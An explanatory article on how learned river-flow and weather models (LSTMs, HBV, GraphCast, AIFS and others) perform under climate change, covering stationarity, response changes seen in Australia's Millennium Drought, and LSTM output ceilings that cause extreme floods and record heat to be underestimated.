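# Learned environmental models in a changing climate, and whether adapting them with little local data keeps them reliable

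## Stationarity and the models that learn from past records

A learned environmental model is a computer program that predicts some part of the natural world, such as next week's weather or the flow of a river, from statistical patterns in past measurements. Several weather and flood services now run such models every day. But the climate that produced their training measurements is changing. If a model becomes less accurate as a result, one possible remedy is to adjust it with a few recent local observations. Researchers have studied both the problem and the remedy most closely for rivers.

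### Stationarity and the 100-year flood

Stationarity is the assumption that a variable keeps the same probability distribution over time, apart from the yearly cycle. This definition follows *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, *Science*, 2008). A stationary river still has wet and dry years, but the odds of each stay fixed. Hydrologists can estimate those odds from the measured record, with less error as the record grows longer.

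Estimates of the "100-year flood" depend heavily on stationarity. The term means the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. To estimate it, a hydrologist fits a probability curve to the highest flow of each year on record and reads off the flow that corresponds to that 1% chance. Few gauges have run for a century, so the curve often extends past the largest measured flood.

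Engineers use numbers of this kind to size levees and dam spillways. In the United States, flood maps mark the land that the 1% flood would cover, and homeowners there generally need flood insurance to get a mortgage. Water rights depend on the averages and dry years in the same records. The Colorado River Compact of 1922, whose negotiators relied on gauge readings from unusually wet years, allotted 15 million acre-feet a year to the states along the river.

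If the yearly chance of a flood is 1%, a house at the edge of the mapped zone has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the yearly chance rises to 2%, the 30-year chance becomes 45%, while the map, the levee and the insurance premium stay the same.

Dams, drainage and changes in land use had long violated the assumption of stationarity, but planners had ways to correct for them. Milly and colleagues argued that, because of climate change, stationarity could no longer be the default assumption, though other hydrologists dispute this. Milly's group pointed out that the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, most of it meant to last for decades. Yet in May 2007 the US Senate rejected an amendment that would have required the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's dams and levees, to account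 for climate change in its projects.

### How warming alters river flow

Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so a storm has more water to release. Warming also raises evaporative demand, the amount of water the air would draw from soil and plants if the water were available. Soils then dry out faster between storms, and the next rain has to refill them before much of it reaches the river.

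In cold regions the timing of river flow changes as well. Precipitation that used to lie as snow until spring now falls as rain and runs off in winter. The remaining snow melts earlier, leaving less water for summer. Shrinking glaciers add to a river's flow for some decades, after which their contribution declines.

These effects oppose each other, so the same warming can raise floods on one river and lower them on another. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) assembled records from 918 catchments in and around the Alps. A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. The median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer in 2000–2023 than in 1960–1990. Observed mean flow was 4.6% to 9.4% lower, depending on which warm years are included. High flow, the level a river exceeds on about four days a year, fell by a similar amount,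 even though warmer air can carry more rain. The team excluded catchments with large reservoirs, so dams are an unlikely explanation.

### Two ways to compute flow from weather

A rainfall–runoff model computes the flow at a point on a river from the weather over the catchment and the catchment's properties, such as elevation, soil and forest cover. This is hard because today's flow depends not only on today's rain but also on how wet the soil was last week and how much snow fell in January, and the model has to carry that information forward.

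A process-based model does so with explicit stores of water. Bohl and colleagues used a common one called HBV, in which snow, soil moisture and groundwater are buckets with flows between them. Each day the model adds precipitation to the snow bucket if the air is cold and passes it on as rain if not. Models of this type usually compute melt from air temperature alone, with a formula such as

melt = C × (T − T₀)

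where T is the day's temperature, T₀ the temperature at which melting starts and C a constant. With C at 3 millimetres per degree, a day four degrees above the threshold melts 12 millimetres of water out of the snowpack. That water enters the soil bucket. Some evaporates, some drains to groundwater and the rest reaches the river. The model conserves mass: every millimetre that enters the catchment must evaporate, flow out or stay in a bucket.

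This version of HBV has 14 constants, which the modeller adjusts for each catchment until simulated flow matches measured flow. A river without a gauge has no measured flow to match, so the modeller uses constants from similar catchments.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network with an internal memory, and it has become the standard deep-learning model for river flow. It has no buckets and no formula for melt. It processes the weather one day at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the cell state, which it updates at each step:

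cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is one entry of yesterday's cell state and gₜ is a candidate for new information. The "forget gate" fₜ and the "input gate" iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value stays and how much of the new one enters. The network computes both gates and the candidate from the day's weather and its own previous output. An entry could come to work like a snowpack. On cold wet days the input gate would open and the value would grow, and on warm days the forget gate would let it decay while predicted flow rose. Such behaviour would come from training, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the gates, until its output fits past flows. LSTMs have learned the build-up and melting of snow in this way from weather and flow data alone.

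The price is a great deal of freedom. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, describe Google's current river model, which works through a year of past weather before each forecast. It has two LSTM layers of 512 cells each, and the connections among the cells of a single layer already amount to about a million weights, against HBV's 14 constants. A plain LSTM is also free to create or lose water. The only physical limit that Bohl and colleagues placed on theirs was that flow could not be negative. (Hybrid models, which combine a neural network with a process-based model, restore some of the constraints.)

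One river does not provide enough data to determine so many weights. Thirty years of daily data come to about 11,000 values, and only a handful of them belong to large floods. Modellers therefore train one LSTM on hundreds or thousands of catchments and give it the fixed properties of each catchment alongside the weather. The network can then learn how steep slopes or deep soils change the response to rain, and apply that to a river whose flow was not in its training data. Weather that is rare in one catchment may also be common in another. HBV, by contrast, usually works best when modellers calibrate it to one catchment at a time.

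### How hydrologists score a model

The most common score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

The sums run over all days. A perfect simulation scores 1. A model no better than a constant forecast of the average flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Four days are enough to show the arithmetic, with flows in cubic metres per second and a mean observed flow of 5:

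| Day | Observed | Simulated | Squared error | Squared distance of observed flow from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 26 |

The NSE is 1 − 5/26, or 0.81. The formula squares the errors, so the missed peak on day 3 accounts for four-fifths of the lost score.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, combines three comparisons. Correlation (r) measures whether simulated flow rises and falls at the right times. Variability (α) is the standard deviation of the simulated flow divided by that of the observed flow, and bias (β) is the ratio of the two means:

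KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

In the example, r is 0.99 and β is 0.95, both close to perfect, but α is only 0.58 because the simulation is too flat. The low α brings the KGE down to 0.58, well below the NSE. A constant forecast of the mean has a KGE of about −0.41 and an NSE of 0, so a KGE of 0 is not equivalent to an NSE of 0, although Cohen and colleagues treat it as such. Some studies use a modified KGE, which divides each standard deviation by its mean before comparing them.

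Bohl and colleagues divided their 918 catchments into five groups and tested the LSTM on each group after training it on the other four. Its median NSE for 1960–1990 was 0.79 on the rivers left out of training. HBV reached 0.66 when calibrated to each river's own record and scored on the same years, and 0.56 with borrowed constants. The LSTM's lead is large, but the test covers the same three decades as the training data.

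### Learned models in use at the end of 2026

Google uses a learned model to forecast river floods. According to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, an interview on Google's website, the company's flood forecasts cover 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live, and predict river floods up to seven days ahead. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* page puts the number of people served by the river forecasts on its Flood Hub website at 700 million. Google also sends alerts through Search, Maps and Android phones, so the public can act on them directly. Aid groups use them too. In 2025, the charity GiveDirectly paid cash to people in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose.

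Accuracy depends heavily on whether the river has a gauge. For forecasts seven days ahead, Cohen and colleagues report a median NSE of 0.64 where the training data included the river's own flow and 0.48 where they did not. The people who most need warnings usually live where data are scarce, so the lower figure applies to many of them.

In June 2026 Google released the code. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) presents the release as a way for national services to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own local records. The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested the system and helped establish that its forecasts are comparable in quality to those of locally calibrated process-based models. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water, has run a pilot study with Google and the national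 services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has taken learned models further in weather forecasting than in river forecasting. Its learned weather model, AIFS, became operational in 2025, and ECMWF moved to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues report in *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era* that AIFS forecasts have also fed the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems since September 2025. Water managers and humanitarian responders rely on both systems, which still use process-based models to calculate river flow from the weather.

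ECMWF's learned river model is still exploratory. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on more than 18,000 basins and obtained a median modified KGE of 0.66 on years outside the training period. The model produced no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year size, but it missed some real floods, especially the rarest.

The division is similar in the United States. NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, runs three global weather models that use AI, which its forecasters use alongside physics-based ones. The latest upgrade to the main AI model took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). Regional river forecast centres receive output from the National Water Model, and a technical note, *Machine Learning for a Heterogeneous Water Modeling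 Framework* (2025), describes work to add LSTMs to future versions. The US Geological Survey already uses LSTMs to forecast river drought 1 to 13 weeks ahead at more than 3,000 gauges. Hammond, Goodling and colleagues (2026) call the public tool for these forecasts experimental in *Machine learning generated streamflow drought forecasts for the conterminous United States (CONUS)*.

South Korea began using AI in its official flood warnings in 2024, with new river-level predictions every ten minutes. Asia Business Daily's *This Year's 170 Flood Warnings a Record High* reports 170 warnings that year, up from 96 the year before. The environment ministry credited AI for the increase, but it had also raised the number of warning points from 75 to 223, so we can tell little about accuracy from the count alone.

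WMO's *Artificial intelligence* page states that human forecasters remain responsible for public warnings. It also cautions that AI models may perform less well in conditions that differ from their training data.

ECMWF saw a case of this in its own weather model, AIFS, without any change in the climate. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by ECMWF's physics-based system. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that an upgrade to that system raised the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. The developers fine-tuned the model on recent data, including about five and a half months of output from the upgraded system, and the added error disappeared almost everywhere. A small amount remained for Arctic temperatures, probably because those months contained too little winter sea ice.

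Few-shot adaptation applies the same idea to a changed river or region, using two weeks to a few years of daily observations. It is meant to make a model already trained on thousands of places accurate again in one of them, without waiting several decades for a new record.

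## Deciding whether the weather, the catchment or only chance has changed

Few-shot adaptation helps only if something has changed that local observations can correct for. A river model may have become less accurate because the weather has shifted to conditions it handles badly, or because the catchment now produces a different flow from the same weather. A few unusual years can also make a sound model look poor, and retraining it on those years could make it worse. Operators therefore have to look for the cause before changing the model.

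### Input shift and response change

Let x stand for the weather over a catchment during the past year and y for today's flow. The probability of seeing a particular combination of the two splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is how often each kind of weather occurs. The factor p(y | x) is the probability of each flow given that weather, which is the catchment's response. An input shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. A response change is a change in p(y | x), so that the same recorded weather produces a different flow. (Machine-learning researchers usually call these covariate shift and concept drift.)

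A 100-year flood estimate comes from flow records alone, which reflect both the weather and the catchment's response to it, so a change in either can make the estimate wrong. A rainfall–runoff model takes the weather, including hotter summers, as input, so it needs only the catchment's response, p(y | x), to stay fixed. If the model has learned the true response to all the weather that the new climate brings, it needs no new flow data, because its error for any given weather is the same as before.

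A model's average error can still rise even if neither the catchment nor the model has changed. Suppose a model is off by 5% in ordinary years and by 30% in very dry ones. If very dry years go from one in ten to four in ten, the average error doubles from 7.5% to 15%. It is also hard for a model to be accurate in all the weather that the new climate brings, because the training record contains few extremes and the new climate may bring weather outside its range.

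No model can correct for a change in how a catchment responds to weather without new observations. A trained model always gives the same output for the same inputs. If two catchments have identical weather and identical recorded properties, but one has started to yield a fifth less water, the model will predict the same flow for both. It must then be wrong about at least one of them, however many rivers it trained on. Telling the two apart requires a measurement that differs between them, either of the flow itself or of whatever made the flow differ.

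A simple water balance shows the size of the problem. A catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, loses 600 mm to evaporation and yields 400 mm of flow. Annual rainfall then drops to 900 mm. The last two columns of the table are for a model that reproduces the old response exactly.

| Case | Rain (mm) | Evaporation (mm) | Flow (mm) | Predicted flow (mm) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
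| Before | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Less rain, same response | 900 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Less rain, changed response | 900 | 660 | 240 | 300 | 25% too high |

In the middle row, a 10% cut in rain produces a 25% cut in flow with no change in the catchment. In dry regions, the percentage drop in flow is usually two to three times the percentage drop in rain, according to *The influence of multiyear drought on the annual rainfall-runoff relationship* (Saft, Western and colleagues, 2015). The evidence of a response change is therefore the gap between 300 and 240 mm, not the steep drop in flow during a drought. To find that gap, a hydrologist has to compare the new dry years with equally dry years from earlier in the record.

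### Causes missing from the model's inputs

The line between the two kinds of change depends on what the model receives as input. Flow also depends on the level of the groundwater, g, which few models receive. The response that such a model learns is an average over groundwater levels:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, g) × p(g | x)

Suppose that 900 mm of rain in a year produces 300 mm of flow when the water table is high and 240 mm when it is low. If the table is low in one out of ten years with that much rain, the average flow is 294 mm. After a long drought, the table may be low in nine out of ten such years, and the average drops to 246 mm. The relationship between flow, the year's weather and the water table, p(y | x, g), has not changed. But a model that takes only one year of weather as input, as Google's does, receives the same inputs for a dry year after nine dry ones as for a dry year after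 nine wet ones, so a decade-long shift in the weather looks like a change in the catchment's response.

Giving the model measured groundwater levels or a longer weather history could turn the problem back into an input shift, provided the training data include low water tables. Vegetation, land use and carbon dioxide raise the same difficulty. With more carbon dioxide in the air, plants can narrow their pores and lose less water, but they may also grow more leaves. Carbon dioxide has risen alongside temperature, so one river's record is unlikely to be enough to separate their effects.

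Drying can also increase the yield. Saft and colleagues cite the Sahel, where streams carried more water during a 40-year drought because vegetation died back and the bare soil formed a crust that shed the rain.

Measurement errors can also make an unchanged catchment appear to have changed. Most river gauges record the height of the water, and hydrologists convert height to flow with a rating curve. If a flood scours the river bed, the old curve gives the wrong flow.

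### The Millennium Drought

The best-documented change in how catchments respond to rainfall occurred in south-eastern Australia during the Millennium Drought, which lasted from about 1997 to 2010. The drought covered more than 500,000 square kilometres and in many places was the longest in 100 to 150 years of records.

Saft and colleagues started with 228 catchments that had no large reservoirs or irrigation schemes. In 139 of them they found at least one dry period of seven years or more. For each dry period they fitted the equation

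Q = a₀ + a₁I + a₂P + e

Here P is a year's rainfall and Q is that year's flow, transformed so that the two follow a straight line. I is 1 in the drought years and 0 otherwise, and e is the leftover error. If a₁ is zero, the drought years lie on the same line as the rest of the record. If a₁ is negative, the same rain produced less flow during the drought.

The relationship between rainfall and flow changed significantly at the 5% level in 70 of the 124 catchments with data for the Millennium Drought, almost always towards less flow for the same rain. Chance alone would produce about six such results. After a stricter correction for the number of tests, 48% of the catchments still showed a change. The extra loss was most often between 30% and 70% of the flow that the old relationship gave for a typical drought year's rain. A model that still follows the old relationship predicts 43% too much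 flow when the loss is 30%, and more than three times the real flow when it is 70%.

There was no sign of this in earlier droughts. Only 3 of the 34 dry periods showed a significant change, and in all three flow was higher than expected. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* tested five conventional rainfall–runoff models in 155 Australian catchments and found that they overestimated flow during the dry years, which is the direction of error expected from the arithmetic.

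Many rivers stayed low when the rain returned. In a 2021 *Science* study, Tim Peterson and colleagues examined 161 catchments in the state of Victoria using a hidden Markov model, which assigns each year to one of up to three unobserved states, each with its own relationship between rain and flow. The method adds a second or third state only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. It also estimates when each catchment switched states, whereas Saft's team chose the dates beforehand.

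Monash University's *Victoria's water catchments may not recover from drought* reports that 51% of the catchments had switched to a low-flow state eight years into the drought. By mid-2017, more than seven years after the drought ended, 37% had not recovered, and about 80% of those showed no sign of recovering soon. The university puts the loss at 30% of the flow from the same rain, though its magazine puts it at "up to 30%" in Monash Lens' *Uneven flow* (2021). The study found no explanation in land cover, seasonal rainfall or the way the gauges worked.

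*Comparing drivers of hydrological shifts across regions* (Campion, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same method more widely, to 254 catchments in eastern Australia, and found that 129 had shifted to a lower flow and 45 of these later recovered. *Hydrological non-stationarity in the northern Murray-Darling Basin* (Gardiya Weligamage, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) found shifts in 11 of 39 catchments in the northern Murray–Darling Basin, with losses of 22% to 52%. Seven of these shifts began between 1985 and 1993, before the Millennium Drought. Nine of the 11 lasted through several wet years to the end of the record in 2023, so a forecaster there could not simply have waited for the old response to return.

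### Why the catchments changed

Hydrologists still disagree about the cause. In *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2022), a large group of specialists compared 24 possible explanations with the evidence. They judged 3 plausible and 11 plausible with reservations, and rejected 10 as inconsistent with the data. The leading explanation combines the drought's unusual length with falling groundwater.

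When the water table is high, groundwater seeps into the stream and keeps the valley floor wet, so new rain runs off quickly. Groundwater can keep a river flowing through one or two dry years, which may be why short droughts did not change how the river responds to rain. After many years without enough rain to refill the groundwater, the water table falls below the stream bed. The stream then loses its groundwater supply and may leak water into the ground, while new rain must first wet a deeper layer of dry soil.

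Peterson's group emphasized the role of plants more. Physics Today's *Droughts may permanently change watersheds and ecosystems* puts the average loss of runoff at 92 mm a year and reports that vegetation in the unrecovered catchments was using a larger share of the rain than before the drought. The reason is unclear. In the northern basin, Gardiya Weligamage and colleagues could not identify a main cause. For example, evaporative demand and small farm dams had increased about as much in the stable catchments as in the shifted ones.

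Western Australia shows that a hidden variable can also conceal a change. Campion and colleagues found that 34 of 54 catchments there had shifted, and only 3 of those recovered. Most of the shifted catchments were forested, whereas in the east forested catchments were the least likely to shift. The researchers explain this difference by when farmers cleared the land. Crops and pasture use less water than forest, so groundwater rises for decades after clearing. Of the clearing each state had done by 1982, Victoria had completed 99% by 1945, but Western Australia only 46%. Groundwater under the western farmland was therefore still rising when the climate began to dry in the 1970s, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

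The explanation is still a hypothesis, because many of the catchments have no groundwater measurements. If it is right, those farmed catchments could start to lose flow once the groundwater stops rising, and a model that has predicted flow well there for forty years would begin to overestimate it. A stable relationship between rain and flow is therefore weaker evidence of a stable catchment than it seems.

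### How slow natural fluctuation can look like change

Several hydrologists rejected the 2008 claim by Milly's group that stationarity was dead. Their main objection was that wet years and wet decades tend to cluster in river records even when the underlying odds never change. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, pointed out that hydrologists had known for more than forty years that a stationary process with such clustering can produce records that appear to have a trend. He wrote that no one can be sure an apparent trend is real, however long it has lasted.

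Long memory makes averages much less certain. If years are independent and their flows have standard deviation σ, the average of n years has a standard error of σ/√n, or 0.18σ for 30 years. With long memory the standard error is σ/n^(1−H), where H, the Hurst coefficient, is 0.5 for independent years and closer to 1 for more persistent ones. At H = 0.8 it is 0.51σ for 30 years, nearly three times as large. The difference between two successive 30-year averages can then look like strong evidence of change to someone who assumes the years are independent.

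The critics also objected to the usual remedy, a model whose statistics change over time. *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, 2014) argues that such a model has to estimate more parameters from the same data. Its predictions have less bias if it describes the change correctly, but more variance. For example, when a straight-line trend is fitted to 30 independent years, its value for the final year has about twice the standard error of a plain average. If the trend is extended another 30 years, the standard error is about five times that of the average.

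Montanari and Koutsoyiannis think the extra variance is worth accepting only when a known cause makes the change predictable, as when records show how much of the catchment has become urban. Unreliable climate projections could increase the bias as well. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Stationarity is undead* after reworking three published American examples with their uncertainties included. When the form of the change came only from fitting the data, the more complicated models brought no practical gain in accuracy and could give physically inconsistent results.

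Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, conceded that the flow record alone may not reveal the effect of climate change and that additional parameters add variance. But they asked whether planners should ignore an uncertainty because it is hard to quantify. Physics gives strong reasons to expect the water cycle to change, and the effect will grow over the decades that a dam or levee lasts. The larger danger may then be a type II error, failing to recognise a trend that exists. Milly's group also noted that some critics wanted planners to allow for more uncertainty in future than in the past, which implies a distribution that widens over time and so is not stationary.

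That last point is partly about words, but the two sides also disagree about what a forecaster should do. The critics would have the forecaster keep a model fitted to the whole record, with a wider margin of error to allow for long memory, and change it only for a cause whose future course is predictable. Milly's group would have the forecaster use climate theory and models together with the data to include the expected effect of warming before it is statistically significant, and carry the uncertainty of those projections into the forecast. Both sides want the gauges kept running, and neither would trust a trend line extended from one river's record.

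The critics have the stronger case on method, since the variance they describe can also undermine any attempt to adjust a large model with a few local observations. But Milly's group is more convincing about what to expect, because failing to detect a trend in a short, noisy record is weak evidence that none exists.

But the dispute matters less for forecasting next year's flow than for designing a dam. A hidden Markov model with constant probabilities of switching between states can be a stationary process, so a hydrologist could regard Victoria's low-flow years as one phase of a stationary system. The hydrologist would still have to work out which phase each river was in. Under either view, a 2018 forecast for one of the unrecovered rivers would probably have been too high if it ignored the flows measured since 2010.

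## How trained models fail on events beyond their record

A larger storm can produce a flood bigger than any in the training data, even if the catchment responds to rain as it always has. HBV then applies the same equations to more water. An LSTM's prediction depends on its internal arithmetic and the weights it learned in training, and in several experiments it predicted far too little flow.

### Why an LSTM has a highest possible flow

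An LSTM does not read the flow directly from its cell state. Each day it turns every entry c of the cell state into a hidden value h, and then adds up the hidden values to get the flow Q:

h = o × tanh(c)

Q = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Each hidden value in the network is the product of the output gate o, which lies between 0 and 1, and a tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1, so it can never be larger than 1. Training sets the weights w and the bias b, which then stay fixed, so the predicted flow can never exceed b plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. A network with three cells, weights of 4, 3 and 2 and a bias of 1 cannot predict more than 10 mm a day, whether 100 mm of rain falls or 1,000. Flow is divided by the catchment's area here to give it the same unit as rain. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) derives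 this limit, which anyone who has the weights and bias can compute without running the model.

The limit is tighter for short storms. Each day the network adds i × g to the cell state, and neither factor can be larger than 1, so one day of rain can raise an entry by at most 1, however hard it rains. If the cell state starts at zero, the example network can predict at most 7.9 mm on the first day of a storm, 9.7 mm on the second and just under 10 mm on the third.

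Training does not always put the ceiling far above the largest flood, because it minimises the average squared error over all days, and very few of those days are floods. Squaring gives a badly missed flood more weight, but if the inputs cannot distinguish a moderate flood from a huge one, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average flow across both kinds. Suppose the same recorded weather produced 20 mm of flow nine times and 100 mm once. The best prediction is then 28 mm, which is far too low for the 100 mm flood.

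The data do not determine the shape of a model's rainfall-runoff curve beyond the largest event on record. If the biggest storm brought 100 mm of rain, a curve that keeps rising after 100 mm and one that flattens there fit the record equally well, so which one a model produces depends on its structure. An LSTM's curve tends to flatten because of its tanh function and gates, while HBV's continues in a nearly straight line because its buckets drain in proportion to their contents. Many hydrologists would expect a real catchment's curve to bend upwards instead, because a growing share of each extra millimetre should run off as more of the ground becomes saturated.

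### Floods larger than any in the training data

In an early test, Frame and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained LSTMs on US catchments, leaving out the years that contained large floods, and then tested them on those years. The LSTM remained relatively accurate compared with both the bucket-type Sacramento Model and the US National Water Model, though on the most extreme floods it beat one and was slightly worse than the other. A version of the LSTM that had to conserve mass was less accurate on extremes than the plain one.

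*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design on 531 US catchments and added a hybrid model. In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV. The models were trained on 9,489 years in which flow stayed below the 5-year flood (a 20% chance each year) and tested on 3,429 years in which flow exceeded that level. Across the whole of the test years, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV calibrated to each river.

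The LSTM lost its advantage on floods larger than the 25-year flood. On floods larger than the 50-year flood, typical errors rose to nearly 60% for all three models. The LSTM and the hybrid differed less from each other than copies of the same model did when trained from different random starting weights, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

The models went wrong for different reasons, though. The LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In a cluster of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above that limit. The hybrid and HBV have no such limit, but they route every burst of rain through slow buckets, which flattens the peak. In some storms, more water flowed down the river than was recorded as rain, either because the gauges missed some rain or because old snow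 melted. An LSTM can learn to compensate for missing rain, but a model that conserves mass cannot, which may be why the mass constraint hurt performance in the 2022 test.

Leaving known floods out of the training data probably lowered the ceiling on predicted flow, and nobody would do that in practice. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) kept the floods in and trained LSTMs with 64 cells on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments. The largest flow in the data was 183 mm a day, but the ceiling was still 73 mm a day. The training data contained 66 days with flows above that, and the network processed each of them 20 times, but they made up only about 0.01% of the data.

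The team then took 201 very wet days in 25 of the catchments and replaced the rain with "design storms", the statistical estimates of 50-, 100- and 300-year rainfall that engineers use to size structures. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year one-day storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The hybrid's predicted peak flow rose by 51% and the LSTM's by 6%. The LSTM never predicted a flow above 60 mm a day, even when the researchers fed it 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

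Larger networks and more varied data raised these limits, but every ceiling remained below the largest flow in the network's own training data:

| Cells | Training catchments | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow reached (mm/day) | Largest flow in training (mm/day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

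The gates account for much of the gap between the highest flow the model can predict and the flow it did predict. In most one-day storms, the input gate kept the extra rain out of the cell state, or the forget gate discarded most of what was already there. Baste and colleagues also tried a training score that gave more weight to the largest errors, which helped only partly. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

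No one knows what flow these invented storms would have produced, so the experiment tests whether a response is plausible rather than whether it is accurate. On the rain that actually fell on the 201 days, the LSTM had the smaller error, 1.08 mm a day against 1.22 mm for the hybrid. An ordinary accuracy score would have shown this smaller error but not that the LSTM's responses to larger storms were less believable.

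The studies rank the models differently largely because their tasks differed. Frame's group compared the LSTM with older models on measured floods, while Acuña Espinoza's group compared it with a hybrid. Frame's group chose training years by instantaneous peaks and used at most 13 per catchment, whereas Acuña Espinoza's chose them by daily flows, with no such cap. Baste's group examined how the prediction grows as a storm grows. Averages over hundreds of rivers also obscure the ceiling on the model's predictions, because most rivers never come near it. A ceiling of 73 mm a day hardly matters on a lowland river whose worst plausible flood is 20 mm a day, but it would rule the model out for designing a dam on a steep alpine stream.

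### Record heat, cold and wind

A flood forecast for several days ahead also depends on a weather forecast. If a learned weather model underestimates a storm's rainfall, the rainfall input to the river model will be too low.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran the first global test of whether learned weather models can forecast record-breaking weather. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which most such models are trained on. A heat record was any temperature above the highest value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, so a mild day in January could set one. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. Each grid cell and each time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

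Zhang's group compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days of 2020, the AI models forecast wind better than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking events, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated those that occurred. For heat records, the underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. The group saw this as a sign that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

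Scoring forecasts only on days that turned out extreme makes a model that predicts extremes too often look good, because its false alarms don't count. This is known as the "forecaster's dilemma." The researchers therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, and HRES still performed better. It also did better on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. The results for 2018 were similar.

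The study covers two years. It excludes rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases. Its three AI models each give a single forecast rather than a range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected models that give a range to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same data.

### What tests of newer weather models found

Several groups re-examined the question in 2026, one of them with Zhang as a co-author. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested forecasts for 2022 and added Aurora, a newer AI model. Their error rates, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, give the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred:

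| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice for users who consider a missed record worse than about 3.3 false alarms, as a heat-warning service may. Biegert and colleagues found that the models carried similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast them, which a statistical correction can change. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same correction to every model, and GraphCast and Fuxi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including rainfall and record-level thresholds.

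The growing shortfall is also weaker evidence of a cap than it appears, because forecasts without a cap can show the same pattern. Suppose the best possible forecast on many days is 38 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C equally often. The forecasts are on average 3 °C too low on the days that reach at least 40 °C, and 4 °C too low on the days that reach 42 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond the record*, where they also rerun a version of Zhang's test for 2020. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when forecasts were compared with ERA5, but larger errors when they were compared with ECMWF's operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both comparisons.

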